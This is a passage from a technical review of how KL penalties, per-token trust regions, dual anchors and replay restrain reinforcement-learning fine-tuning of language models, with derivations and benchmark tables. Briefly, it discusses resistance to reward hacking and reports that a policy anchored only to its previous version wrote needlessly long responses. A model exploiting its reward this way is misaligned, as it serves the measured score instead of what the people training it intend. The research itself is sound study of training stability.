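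The argument about steps also applies to Flow-GRPO's KL penalty, whose weight of (1 − t)/t is lowest at the start of sampling, where Jena and colleagues would make it highest. UniGRPO weights all steps equally, which is closer to their recommendation. DiverseGRPO applies a stronger penalty at early steps than at late ones. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that DiverseGRPO raised a measure of semantic diversity by 13% to 18% at matched quality. DiverseGRPO also gives extra reward to pictures unlike the rest of their group, so only part of that gain can be credited to the early penalty. Tang and colleagues' repair of distilled image models is clearer evidence that early steps matter most for variety, since correcting the first step alone restored most of the variety those models had lost.

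## Limiting how far each token's probabilities move

In text, the counterpart of a denoising step is a token. Both models assign an exact probability to every possible next token, so training can compare them at each position without estimating anything about hidden paths. The response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities:

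$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

Here y_{<t} is the prefix, the tokens before position *t*. If one token's log-ratio is +2 and another's is −2, the response's log-ratio is zero, although both probabilities have changed more than sevenfold. The squares of the two token log-ratios add up to 8.

Averaging over the new model's responses turns the left side into the reverse KL and the right side into a sum of token-level divergences at prefixes that the new model wrote. The forward KL uses the earlier model's prefixes instead. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that a penalty derived from whole responses therefore determines whose prefixes are used, while a penalty defined token by token leaves that choice open. The choice also matters in on-policy distillation.

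### Signed and squared differences

In the earlier example, the probabilities of two answers move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence averages the two log-ratios under the new model, while a squared penalty takes half the average of their squares.

| | First answer | Second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Log-ratio | +0.59 | −1.61 | |
| Contribution to KL | +0.529 | −0.161 | 0.368 |
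| Contribution to half the mean square | 0.155 | 0.130 | 0.285 |

The second answer lowers the KL, but in the squared version it supplies nearly half the total, even though it is only a tenth of the new model's answers. The two totals almost agree for small changes, and at probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 both are 0.0050. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, therefore recommends half the squared log-ratio as a good, though biased, estimate of the KL.

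Training needs such estimates because it uses only a few sampled responses. The three common ones are called K1, K2 and K3. K1 is the log-ratio itself, and K2 is half its square. K3 is *r* − 1 − log *r*, where *r* is the earlier model's probability divided by the new model's. Since *r* − 1 averages zero over the new model's outputs, K3 has the same average as K1, but K3 is never negative. In the example, the first answer contributes 0.129 to the K3 average and the second contributes 0.239, again totaling 0.368.

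*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that the simple estimate, K1, varies widely between samples and can be negative. With the probabilities above, K1 is negative for a group of eight answers when three or more are the second answer, which happens about 4% of the time. K3 varies much less when the models are close. At 0.55 and 0.45, its standard deviation is about 150 times smaller than K1's. At 0.9 and 0.1, the standard deviations are nearly equal, at 0.67 for K3 and 0.66 for K1.

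### In the reward or in the loss

A developer can put the estimate in the reward or in the loss, and the two placements can have opposite effects. When the estimate is in the reward, the algorithm subtracts β times the estimate from each response's score and treats the result as a fixed number. When it is in the loss, the algorithm differentiates it with respect to the network's weights while holding the sampled responses fixed.

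In the reward, K1 works as intended. The first answer loses 0.59β and the second gains 1.61β, so training moves them back towards equal probability. K2 and K3 lose the sign that gives the direction of this correction, so they reduce the reward for both answers. K3 is 0.14 for the first answer and 2.39 for the second. In this example, the rarer answer therefore receives the larger deduction and becomes rarer still, which moves the new model further from the earlier one.

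K1 has no systematic effect in the loss. Minimising it lowers the log-probability of every sampled answer, but because probabilities must sum to one, these gradients average to zero and leave only noise. K2, half the squared log-ratio, fixes this because its gradient is the log-ratio times the gradient of the log-probability, so the sign of the log-ratio sets the direction of the update. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the gradients for each token, showing that K2 gives the wrong value for the reverse KL but the right gradient, while K3 in the loss gives the forward-KL gradient.

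GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, which on average gives it the forward KL's power to bring back lost answers. If the second answer's probability falls from 0.5 to one in 10,000, the average pull on the odds between the answers stays strong. But nearly all of that pull comes from the one sample in 10,000 that contains the second answer, and a normal training run may rarely draw it.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, with each original model as the anchor.

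| Estimate and place | Average effect of the gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | lowers the reverse KL of whole responses | stable |
| K1 in the loss | none | unstable |
| K3 in the reward | biased, and can increase the difference | collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | biased, towards the forward KL of each token | stable |

With K1 in the loss, training was unstable for Qwen at penalty weights of 0.1 and 1, and for Llama at every weight tried except 0.1. That irregular pattern is consistent with a term that adds noise without restraining the model. K1 in the reward gave the best accuracy on mathematics and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training task. Shah and colleagues did not test K2.

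*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared the K1, K2 and K3 estimates of KL divergence on language models that fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Only K2 trained stably. The K1 estimate fell far below zero, which a true divergence cannot do, and the gradients grew out of control. K3 contains an exponential term, the probability ratio of a whole response, that can become enormous and that K2 avoids.

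Even with the right gradient for each token, a penalty in the loss only adjusts the token's probability at a given prefix. It ignores how the choice of that token affects which prefixes come next and how far the models differ there. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that the token-level gradient is therefore only part of the gradient for the whole response. For example, an opening phrase may be harmless in itself but lead into text where the models disagree strongly. A token-level loss acts on the later disagreement without discouraging the opening, whereas K1 in the reward discourages the opening because it penalizes each token for the log-ratios that follow.

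### A separate limit at every state

Squaring the differences keeps them from cancelling each other out, but a penalty still allows any change that raises the reward enough to outweigh it. A hard limit at each state rules out changes beyond a set size, whatever the reward. TRPO's guarantee required such a limit, but its practical algorithm limits only the average change across states.

Otto, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a practical way to enforce the limit state by state. Their policies output a normal distribution over actions. An extra final layer compares the proposed distribution with the previous policy's at the same state. If the two are close enough, the layer changes nothing. Otherwise it replaces the proposal with the nearest permitted distribution. For the mean, the replacement is

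$$\tilde\mu=\frac{\mu+\omega\,\mu_{\text{old}}}{1+\omega},\qquad \omega=\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{\varepsilon}}-1$$

where d² is the squared distance between the two means, measured relative to the old policy's spread, and ε is the limit. If the old mean is 0, the spread is 1, the proposed mean is 2 and the limit is 0.25, then ω is 3 and the layer returns 0.5.

Gradients pass through this formula, so the network keeps learning from states at the limit. But the layer needs the old policy as an input, so after many updates it would need every earlier policy too. Otto and colleagues avoid this with a penalty that pulls the network's raw output towards the layer's output, so the finished policy only approximates the limited one. The limit can also be applied only at states the policy visits during training. In the paper's benchmarks, the layers did as well as existing methods or better, and depended less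 on small implementation choices.

### TROLL's projection for language models

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes three of the same researchers, adapts the idea to text. It replaces clipping, the usual safeguard in GRPO and in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which GRPO derives from. Clipping uses a ratio, which is each sampled token's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. If the ratio is outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 and the update would push it further out, clipping sets the token's gradient to zero.

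TROLL looks at the whole next-token distribution. If π̃ is the distribution that the network proposes and π_old the one that generated the batch, it solves the following problem at each token:

$$\min_{\hat\pi}\;\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\le\varepsilon$$

The solution is a weighted geometric average of the two distributions:

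$$\hat\pi\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}^{\,\eta/(1+\eta)}\;\tilde\pi^{\,1/(1+\eta)}$$

A short numerical search finds the η that places the result exactly on the limit. If the limit is 0.05 nats, the old split is 50–50 and the proposed split is 90–10, then the projected split is about 66–34.

Most tokens lie within the limit and need no projection. For a token outside it, the training objective uses the projected distribution, and gradients flow through the projection, so the network still learns from that token. A second term in the objective pulls the network's output towards the projected distribution. The finished model runs without the projection, so its outputs stay near the limit only to the extent that this second term worked during training.

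Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,936 entries, far too many to store and project at every position. TROLL keeps the most probable tokens until they cover 99.999% of the probability, up to 64 tokens, and always includes the token the model chose. Five to ten tokens are usually enough. The discarded tokens share a small default probability. Becker and colleagues calculate that the resulting error is about a hundredth of the limit on how far the probabilities can move. Lowering the maximum to 16 tokens harmed training, and raising it to 256 brought no benefit.

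They compared TROLL with clipping under five algorithms that differ mainly in how they judge whether a response was better than expected. The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen3-8B on held-out problems from its training set, DAPO-Math, and on a collection of other mathematics tests:

| Algorithm | DAPO, clipping | DAPO, TROLL | Other tests, clipping | Other tests, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
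| GRPO | 64.0 | 69.1 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3 | 67.4 | 54.9 | 54.6 |
| PPO | 60.2 | 71.5 | 50.8 | 59.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 57.8 |
| GSPO | 0.0 | 70.6 | 0.0 | 58.0 |

With GSPO, clipping made training diverge. On the other tests, TROLL's gain was small with GRPO and absent with Dr. GRPO. On programming problems, TROLL with GRPO raised success rates by 7 to 18 points across model sizes. TROLL and clipping restrained roughly the same share of tokens, so TROLL's advantage did not come from restraining more of them. A tighter limit slowed learning without changing the final result, while a looser limit made the final result worse.

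### Why one limit may not suit every token

Clipping the probability ratio can block small changes in probability and allow large ones. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100 and clipping blocks the update, although the probability has risen by less than 0.001. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81 and is allowed, although the probability has dropped by 0.19. DPPO, a 2026 method by Qi and colleagues, therefore limits the total variation distance at each token, or just the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. It drops an update only if the token is over the limit and the update would move it further from its old probability.

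DPPO still applies the same limit to every token. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue against this in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. First, changing a token alters the context for every token after it, so earlier changes affect more of the response. Second, small changes accumulate, so a response can drift far from anything the old policy would have written even if every token stays under the limit.

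The argument rests on the same approximation as TRPO's, which here ignores the fact that the new policy would have continued the old policy's responses differently. Mao and colleagues bound the resulting error by

$$|\Delta|\;\le\;4\,\xi\,\bar\ell\,\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(T-t)\,u_t$$

where ξ is the largest possible size of the reward, ℓ̄ is the loosest limit at any position, and u_t is the expected total variation distance at position *t*. The factor T − t counts the tokens still to come, so the same change matters most at the start.

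Their method, CPPO, changes DPPO's rule in two ways:

- It multiplies the distance at each token by a weight that falls steadily from 1 at the first position to 0.8 at the last. A limit of 0.15 at the start thus loosens to about 0.19 at the end.
- It keeps a running total of the weighted distances and lowers the next token's limit when that total grows too fast.

Suppose the budget is 0.015 per token and the first token shifts by 0.10. Ignoring the small change in weights, the second token's limit is 0.15 + 0.015 − 0.10 = 0.065, so a second shift of 0.10 would exceed it. If no later token shifts, the limit rises by 0.015 per token until it returns to 0.15 at the eighth token. The limit never blocks updates that move a token's probability back towards the old policy.

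These settings shrink the error bound to about an eighth of its value under a uniform limit, but neither bound is tight enough to guarantee anything at realistic lengths. For 8,000 tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is about 2.9 million under the uniform limit and about 360,000 under CPPO. The theorem supports the form of the rule, but experiments have to show whether the rule helps.

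Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and tested them on three years of AIME, an American competition. They report the best score that each method reached within the same number of training steps, in per cent:

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with clipping | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
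| TRM-Avg, which drops whole responses | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO and DPPO used the same distance measure and the same basic limit, so comparing them is a fair test of how to spread the limit over a response. The largest gain came with the longest responses, which is consistent with the argument, although that run also used the largest model. On the 1.7B model, adding either the position weights or the running budget to DPPO improved the score, and adding both improved it most. Shuffling the weights among positions lowered the score, so their order mattered as well as their values.

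Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, argue that training should accept or reject whole responses rather than individual tokens, because a token dropped from an update remains part of the context for the tokens after it. They compared the two rules on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using the same drift measure and threshold. Training remained stable for 2,160 steps with the whole-response rule but collapsed by step 1,237 with the token rule, as accuracy on one competition benchmark fell from a peak of 51.9% to 26.3% and the training reward fell from 0.18 to 0.01.

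Their token rule was cruder than DPPO's or CPPO's because it dropped every token over the threshold, including those that the update would have moved back. Their training data were also several updates old. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, dropping whole responses based on their average drift did about as well as DPPO and worse than CPPO. Both sets of results support the view that accumulated drift matters, but they conflict on whether to act on tokens or on responses.

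### A squared penalty on the probability shift

Dropping an update stops a token from moving further away but does not bring it back. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace DPPO's cut-off with a penalty, which at each position averages to

$$\frac{1}{2\delta}\sum_a |A(a)|\,\big(\pi(a)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\big)^2$$

Here A(a) is the advantage, the amount by which the response containing token *a* beat expectations. The method, DRPO, multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by

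$$w=1\mp\frac{|\pi-\pi_{\text{old}}|}{\delta}$$

with a minus sign if the update would increase the shift and a plus sign if it would reduce it. For δ = 0.15, an outward update keeps two thirds of its strength at a shift of 0.05 and none at 0.15. At 0.30 the weight is −1, and the update pulls the token back at full strength. Weighting the penalty by the size of the advantage keeps the stopping point at δ for every response. Without that factor, training became less stable and less accurate.

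Across six settings, with models from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and several levels of numerical precision, DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the alternatives. Training with no restraint was sometimes just as good, but its accuracy declined in three of the six settings, in one of them from 25% to 17%. A version that applied the penalty only outside DPPO's limit did almost as well as the full method, so most of the benefit comes from pulling back tokens that have moved past the limit. With a carefully chosen limit, DPPO matched DRPO in one low-precision setting, but the best limit there was four times the best limit at normal precision.

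Yao and colleagues also compared DRPO with a plain KL penalty, which did worse in all six settings. To rule out poor tuning, they tested a K3 penalty with the same advantage weighting as DRPO, and DRPO did better at every penalty strength they tried. They argue that a KL penalty balances the reward at a fixed probability ratio, so it restrains rare tokens too much and common ones too little.

The tuned comparison covers only the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The strength of the penalties is also uncertain. The printed setting for DRPO is δ = 12.5, but a probability can't shift by more than 1, so this setting, taken literally, would keep every weight between 0.92 and 1.08 and no update would ever reverse. The figure may instead be a multiplier on the penalty. These KL penalties measure distance from the policy that generated the batch, so their weak results aren't evidence against a KL penalty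 towards the original model.

The same distinction explains an apparent conflict over the chi-squared divergence. Huang and colleagues recommended it because it heavily penalizes answers that were once rare. Yao and colleagues found a penalty of that type, SPO, unstable for much the same reason. Tokens with a probability of 1% or less made up 7.8% of those sampled, and their large ratios dominated the updates. Huang and colleagues were guarding against a reward model that knows little about answers the original model seldom gave, whereas Yao and colleagues checked answers with a program and needed an update that was not too noisy.

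### The previous policy and the original model

Trust region layers, TROLL, CPPO, DRPO and FlashREINFORCE all limit the distance from a recent policy, usually the one that generated the current batch. After each update, the new policy becomes the reference for the next update. With a limit of 0.15 per update, an answer's probability can rise from 0.50 to 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95 in three updates without exceeding the limit. Such a limit does not bound how far the model moves from the original over thousands of updates.

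The results of these methods are therefore evidence about stability and the accuracy that stable training can reach, not about retention or resistance to reward hacking. The language-model experiments mostly used mathematics and programming problems with automatically checked answers, where the reward is hard to exploit. TROLL kept next-token entropy higher than clipping did, but this entropy only indirectly measures variety between whole answers. Shah and colleagues anchored to the original model, so their results on unfamiliar science questions come closer to testing retention.

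Training on human preferences often uses both anchors, with a KL penalty towards the original model and clipping around the previous policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two come into conflict. Each update has to stay near both models, and as the current policy moves away from the original, the region near both shrinks and may exclude the best responses. They propose a single penalty that divides a total strength β between the two anchors:

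$$\beta\Big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big)$$

Here π₀ is the original model and π_t the current policy. The optimum for one update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y|x)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{A(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is what a single KL penalty would give with a blend of the two models as its anchor. As the current policy improves, the blend moves with it.

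Over repeated updates, the anchor to the original model determines where the policy settles, and the anchor to the current policy only slows its approach. If every update reached this optimum and the rewards stayed fixed, each round would multiply the log-ratio to the original model by 1 − α and then add r/β, apart from a constant for each prompt. The log-ratio would settle at r/(αβ), which is the solution for an ordinary KL penalty towards the original model with strength αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that long-run strength is only 0.005. With α = 0, the log-ratio grows by r/β every round and never settles.

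He and colleagues first added the double penalty to PPO and trained a model to give helpful answers. Its win rate against the original model was 88.4% without clipping and 90.4% with clipping, compared with 80.9% for standard PPO. Removing clipping slightly lowered the win rate, so the conflict with clipping was probably not the main obstacle. The gain may come more from a weaker pull towards the original model.

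Their full method, DAR, has the current policy write responses and then trains on them as in supervised fine-tuning, giving each response the weight

$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{\alpha}e^{A(x,y)/\beta}$$

The restraint is mild at α = 0.1, where a response that has become 100 times as likely as it was originally keeps 63% of its weight. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, DAR won an average of 92.4% of comparisons with the original Qwen2-7B across summarising, helpfulness and harmlessness, while GRPO won 85.2%. Most of the difference came from summarising, where DAR won 98.3% and GRPO won 83.0%. The two were almost level on harmlessness, at 85.8% and 85.5%. Another version with the same double penalty but an ordinary reinforcement-learning update collapsed during training, so DAR's results also depend on its supervised form.

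He and colleagues report that DAR earns more reward for a given amount of KL divergence, too. But they measure DAR's divergence from the blended anchor, which has moved towards the current policy, and the other methods' divergence from the original model. This favours DAR and doesn't show how much of the original model's behaviour DAR keeps.

Their test of α is more direct evidence on reward hacking. Lowering α at a fixed β raised measured performance and lengthened the responses. At α = 0, with only the previous policy as an anchor, the model wrote needlessly long responses, and 8% of them lacked the marker that ends a response.

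## Training on the earlier model's own answers

The token-level limits above act on responses that the model under training, or a recent version of it, has just written, so they can't protect an answer that the model has stopped giving. Replay avoids this problem by using answers from the earlier model, which the developer samples and stores with their prompts before training starts. Each update then includes some of these stored answers, and an extra loss penalises the new model for giving them a low probability.

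### From stored answers to forward KL

The simplest such loss is ordinary next-token training, which adds up −log π over the tokens of a stored answer. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that on the earlier model's own samples this loss equals the forward KL plus a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[-\log\pi(y|x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big)+H(\pi_0)$$

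The entropy H(π₀) depends only on the earlier model, so training cannot change it. If the earlier model gave two answers equally often and the new one gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the average loss is 1.20. Of this, 0.51 is the forward KL and 0.69 is the entropy.

Suppose the earlier model gave each of two answers half the time, and fine-tuning reduces the probability of one of them to one in 10,000. Fresh samples from the fine-tuned model almost never contain that answer, so penalties computed on them rarely bring it back. Eight stored samples from the earlier model have a 255 in 256 chance of including it. When the fine-tuned model trains on such samples, the average gradient pushing up the answer's log-odds equals its old probability minus its new one, which is almost 0.5.

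Replay also changes where reward training settles. If forward KL takes the place of reverse KL in the penalised objective, the optimum for one prompt becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y|x)}{\mu_x-r(x,y)}$$

where μₓ makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.1. The worse answer keeps a probability of 4.8%, compared with 0.005% under reverse KL. At the same β, forward KL therefore preserves much more of what the earlier model did, including its bad answers.

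These formulas assume unlimited samples. With only one stored answer per prompt, the model minimises next-token loss by giving that answer every time, so storing few answers per prompt can itself make the model's outputs less varied.

### Old states and new states in games and robots

In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) had already compared the two sources of examples in control policies, where the stored items are states. They tested two anchors that use the same divergence, KL(π₀‖π), at each state. Replay averages it over states from the earlier policy's training, while kickstarting averages it over states that the new policy visits.

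The first test was NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The starting policy had learned by imitating a rule-based bot and scored about 5,000 points. Fine-tuning it on the game score without an anchor made it worse, and it never recovered. Kickstarting raised the score to over 10,000, and replay gave the second-highest score.

The order reversed in two settings where the starting policy knew only the later part of the task. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the policy had practised from the seventh room onwards and now had to start from the first. In a simulated robot-arm task, it had learned only the last two of four stages. Replay worked best in both settings, and the robot policy trained with it completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. Fine-tuning without an anchor did hardly better than training from scratch. Kickstarting failed completely because it held the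 new policy to the old one's outputs in early states where the old policy had never trained.

NetHack contains a smaller case of the same kind. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon, brings no immediate points but unlocks useful equipment. Early in fine-tuning the agent never got that far, so kickstarting had no Sokoban states to work with, and the agent had difficulty retaining the skill. Replay kept training the agent on Sokoban throughout.

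Wołczyk and colleagues conclude that kickstarting may be enough when the starting policy imitates an expert reasonably well in every state, and that replay suits skills the new policy doesn't yet get to use. Their results also qualify the finding that training on reward causes little forgetting. A policy that has to learn to reach later states gets no reward signal from them at first, and its behaviour in those states can decay before it reaches them.

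### Text that a language model writes for itself

Marek and colleagues studied replay in supervised fine-tuning, the setting in which language models forget most. They first trained a two-million-parameter model on four arithmetic tasks in turn. Without replay, the model lost its ability to do the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. When a frozen copy of the current model generated examples of the old tasks for replay before each new task, the model forgot nothing.

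They then trained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. Replaying text the model had written itself preserved its performance on web text as well as replaying the original training data did. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more than it did with replay.

In the largest test, Marek and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, on about 200,000 examples. Meta has not released the model's training data, and nobody knows which prompts would cover everything it learned. They therefore had the original model generate text from only the marker that opens a text. The passages resembled its pretraining data and included the start of a clinical-trial report and some Python code. Replaying this text with a KL loss eliminated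 forgetting "almost entirely", as measured by average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

The KL loss compares the two models' full next-token distributions at each position in the stored text, whereas next-token training uses only the token that appears there. On self-written text both have the same average gradient, but the KL loss is less noisy, and it protected old abilities slightly better in the mathematics experiment. The difference was much larger when Marek and colleagues replayed the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. The KL loss worked as well on this data as on self-written text, but next-token training caused more forgetting than no replay at all. They suggest that next-token training made Llama learn the other model's data, while the KL loss only trained it to keep its predictions the same.

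Replay also failed when the network had no spare capacity. A six-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter couldn't learn Spanish without losing English, however strong the penalty, but a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and none involved a reward.

### Rehearsing only what the model already solves

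*The Choice of Divergence* applies replay to reward training. Its method, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers per problem from the earlier model. Problems that the model nearly always solves go into a rehearsal set. On this set, the only loss is a divergence from the earlier model, computed on stored correct answers. The remaining problems get ordinary reward training with no divergence penalty, so the anchor does not slow progress where the earlier model was weak.

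One version uses forward KL, and the other uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two and never exceeds 0.69 nats. This limit keeps extreme answers from dominating an update, but it also makes lost answers harder to recover. Once a stored answer has fallen to 1/5,000 of its old probability, the Jensen–Shannon divergence pulls it back about 1,300 times more weakly than forward KL does.

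*The Choice of Divergence* reports results for Llama 3.1 8B trained to write database queries. In the table, the Bird benchmark matches the training data and Spider covers other databases. "One answer" is the success rate of the model's single most probable answer, and "16 tries" is the share of problems that at least one of 16 samples solves. The last column averages six mathematics benchmarks, with 8 to 64 tries each. All figures are percentages.

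| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 tries | Spider, 16 tries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, a GRPO variant | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

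On Bird, reverse KL retained as much as forward KL. The two differed on other tasks, where both versions of DPH-RL stayed close to the earlier model but reverse KL did worse in mathematics than training with no penalty.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence, because DPH-RL also stops reward training on problems the model has mastered. With the Jensen–Shannon term at a twentieth of its usual weight, DPH-RL still scored 80.8 on Spider, compared with 76.7 for DAPO and 84.1 at the usual weight. About half of the gain over DAPO may therefore come from separating mastered problems from the rest.

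The split also affects accuracy. Applying both losses to every problem gave the best results over 16 tries, 76.6 on Bird and 90.3 on Spider, but the single-answer score fell to 57.4, below plain GRPO. The earlier model had solved many of those problems only once in eight attempts, so the new model could satisfy both the reward and the anchor by copying the one stored solution. Rehearsing only the 692 problems that the earlier model solved in all eight attempts, 8% of the total, gave 61.4 on Bird for a single answer and 73.5 over 16 tries.

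### Replay that waits for a decline

A fixed replay loss acts on every stored answer, even those the new model still gives as often as before. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) present Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), which applies the loss only to answers that have become less likely.

The first experiment used a toy model to show how a correct way of solving a problem can vanish by chance. The model chose among 300 possible responses, including two groups of correct responses that earned equal rewards. With only 8 to 32 samples per update, random fluctuations gradually favoured one group over the other, even when both started equally likely. In 832 of 900 runs, one group became so rare that an average update contained less than one sample of it. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered within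 the next 200 updates, although every run included a KL penalty.

For the real experiments, Li and colleagues drew 128 solutions per problem from the earlier model, kept the correct ones and stored up to three that differed most in meaning. For each token of a stored solution, TAR computes the drop in log-probability since training began:

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_0(y_t|x,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

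If b is the average drop over the solution and φ(u) = max(1 − e^(−u), 0), the loss for that solution is

$$\varphi(b)\;\frac{\sum_t\varphi(\delta_t)\,\big(-\log\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})\big)}{\sum_t\varphi(\delta_t)}$$

The factor φ(b) sets how strongly to replay the solution, and the weights φ(δ_t) direct the correction to the tokens that have lost probability. A token whose probability has halved gets a weight of 0.5, and a token at least as likely as before gets a weight of 0. Because b is a signed average, gains on some tokens can offset losses on others and stop the replay.

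The researchers count a solution as forgotten when the final model gives the full solution at most a tenth of its original probability. This is a strict test for long answers, since a 300-token solution becomes ten times less likely if each token's probability falls by only 0.8%. With a drop that small, φ(b) is also only about 0.008, so TAR corrects small drifts very gently.

By this measure, TAR forgot between 0% and 4% of the earlier model's correct solutions. Li and colleagues describe forgetting under GRPO as severe. Mixing the stored solutions into GRPO's sample groups reduced forgetting only partly. Replay without gates, which adds a next-token loss on the stored solutions, kept about as many correct solutions as TAR. TAR's forgetting rate was also low for correct solutions that were not in the store and for questions outside the training set.

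The next table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for the larger of the two models, Qwen2.5 1.5B. Equation variety is the share of distinct equations among eight responses to a problem, and variety of meaning is the average dissimilarity between the responses.

| Training | One try (%) | Eight tries (%) | Equation variety | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 36.7 | 59.9 | 0.482 | 0.076 |
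| GRPO | 37.9 | 60.2 | 0.401 | 0.055 |
| DPH-RL | 38.5 | 58.1 | 0.429 | 0.062 |
| GRPO and replay without gates | 37.6 | 59.3 | 0.439 | 0.069 |
| TAR | 41.2 | 61.1 | 0.435 | 0.064 |
| TAR without φ(b) | 38.5 | 58.7 | 0.476 | 0.075 |

TAR had the best accuracy but recovered only about two fifths of the variety that GRPO lost. Keeping the probability of stored solutions high is evidently not enough to make samples as varied as before. Some of the earlier model's variety also came from wrong answers, which TAR never stores.

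Removing φ(b) restored variety almost to its original level, but mainly because the model had hardly changed. A gate that switched fully on at the first sign of decline had a similar effect. The model therefore seems able to learn because TAR responds only weakly to small drifts.

TAR's accuracy gains are uncertain. One of the six benchmarks has only 40 problems, and four of those problems account for half of TAR's lead over GRPO when the model gets one try per problem. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, TAR scored 24.9% with one try and GRPO scored 24.8%.

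### A one-sided anchor for outdated corrections

Replay can also protect a model from training data that is worse than its own output. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) addresses machine translation at Amazon, where the available human feedback consists of corrections to an older system's output. The current model, GPT-OSS 120B, already translates better than those corrected texts in most respects, but they are still useful for teaching style. DPO treats the corrected text as the better answer and may make the model more likely to produce it, even though the model's own translation would be better.

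StalePO instead tends to lower the probability of both the old output and its correction, with a larger reduction for the old output. This leaves open where the freed probability goes. An anchor therefore protects one translation, *y_b*, that the model itself wrote before training:

$$\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_0(y_b|x)}{\pi(y_b|x)}\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 if the model's own translation becomes half as likely and zero if it becomes more likely, so the anchor penalizes only decreases. StalePO also adds a forward KL term at each token of the two older texts, to discourage the model from concentrating probability on a few dominant tokens.

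Dhaipule and colleagues measured the share of English-to-Hindi translations that passed all seven quality checks by another language model. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points:

| Training | Change |
|---|---|
| DPO | −0.4 |
| DPO with the anchor | −0.2 |
| DPO with the token-level KL | +0.5 |
| Downward term alone | +0.6 |
| Downward term and anchor | +7.4 |
| All three parts of StalePO | +14.9 |

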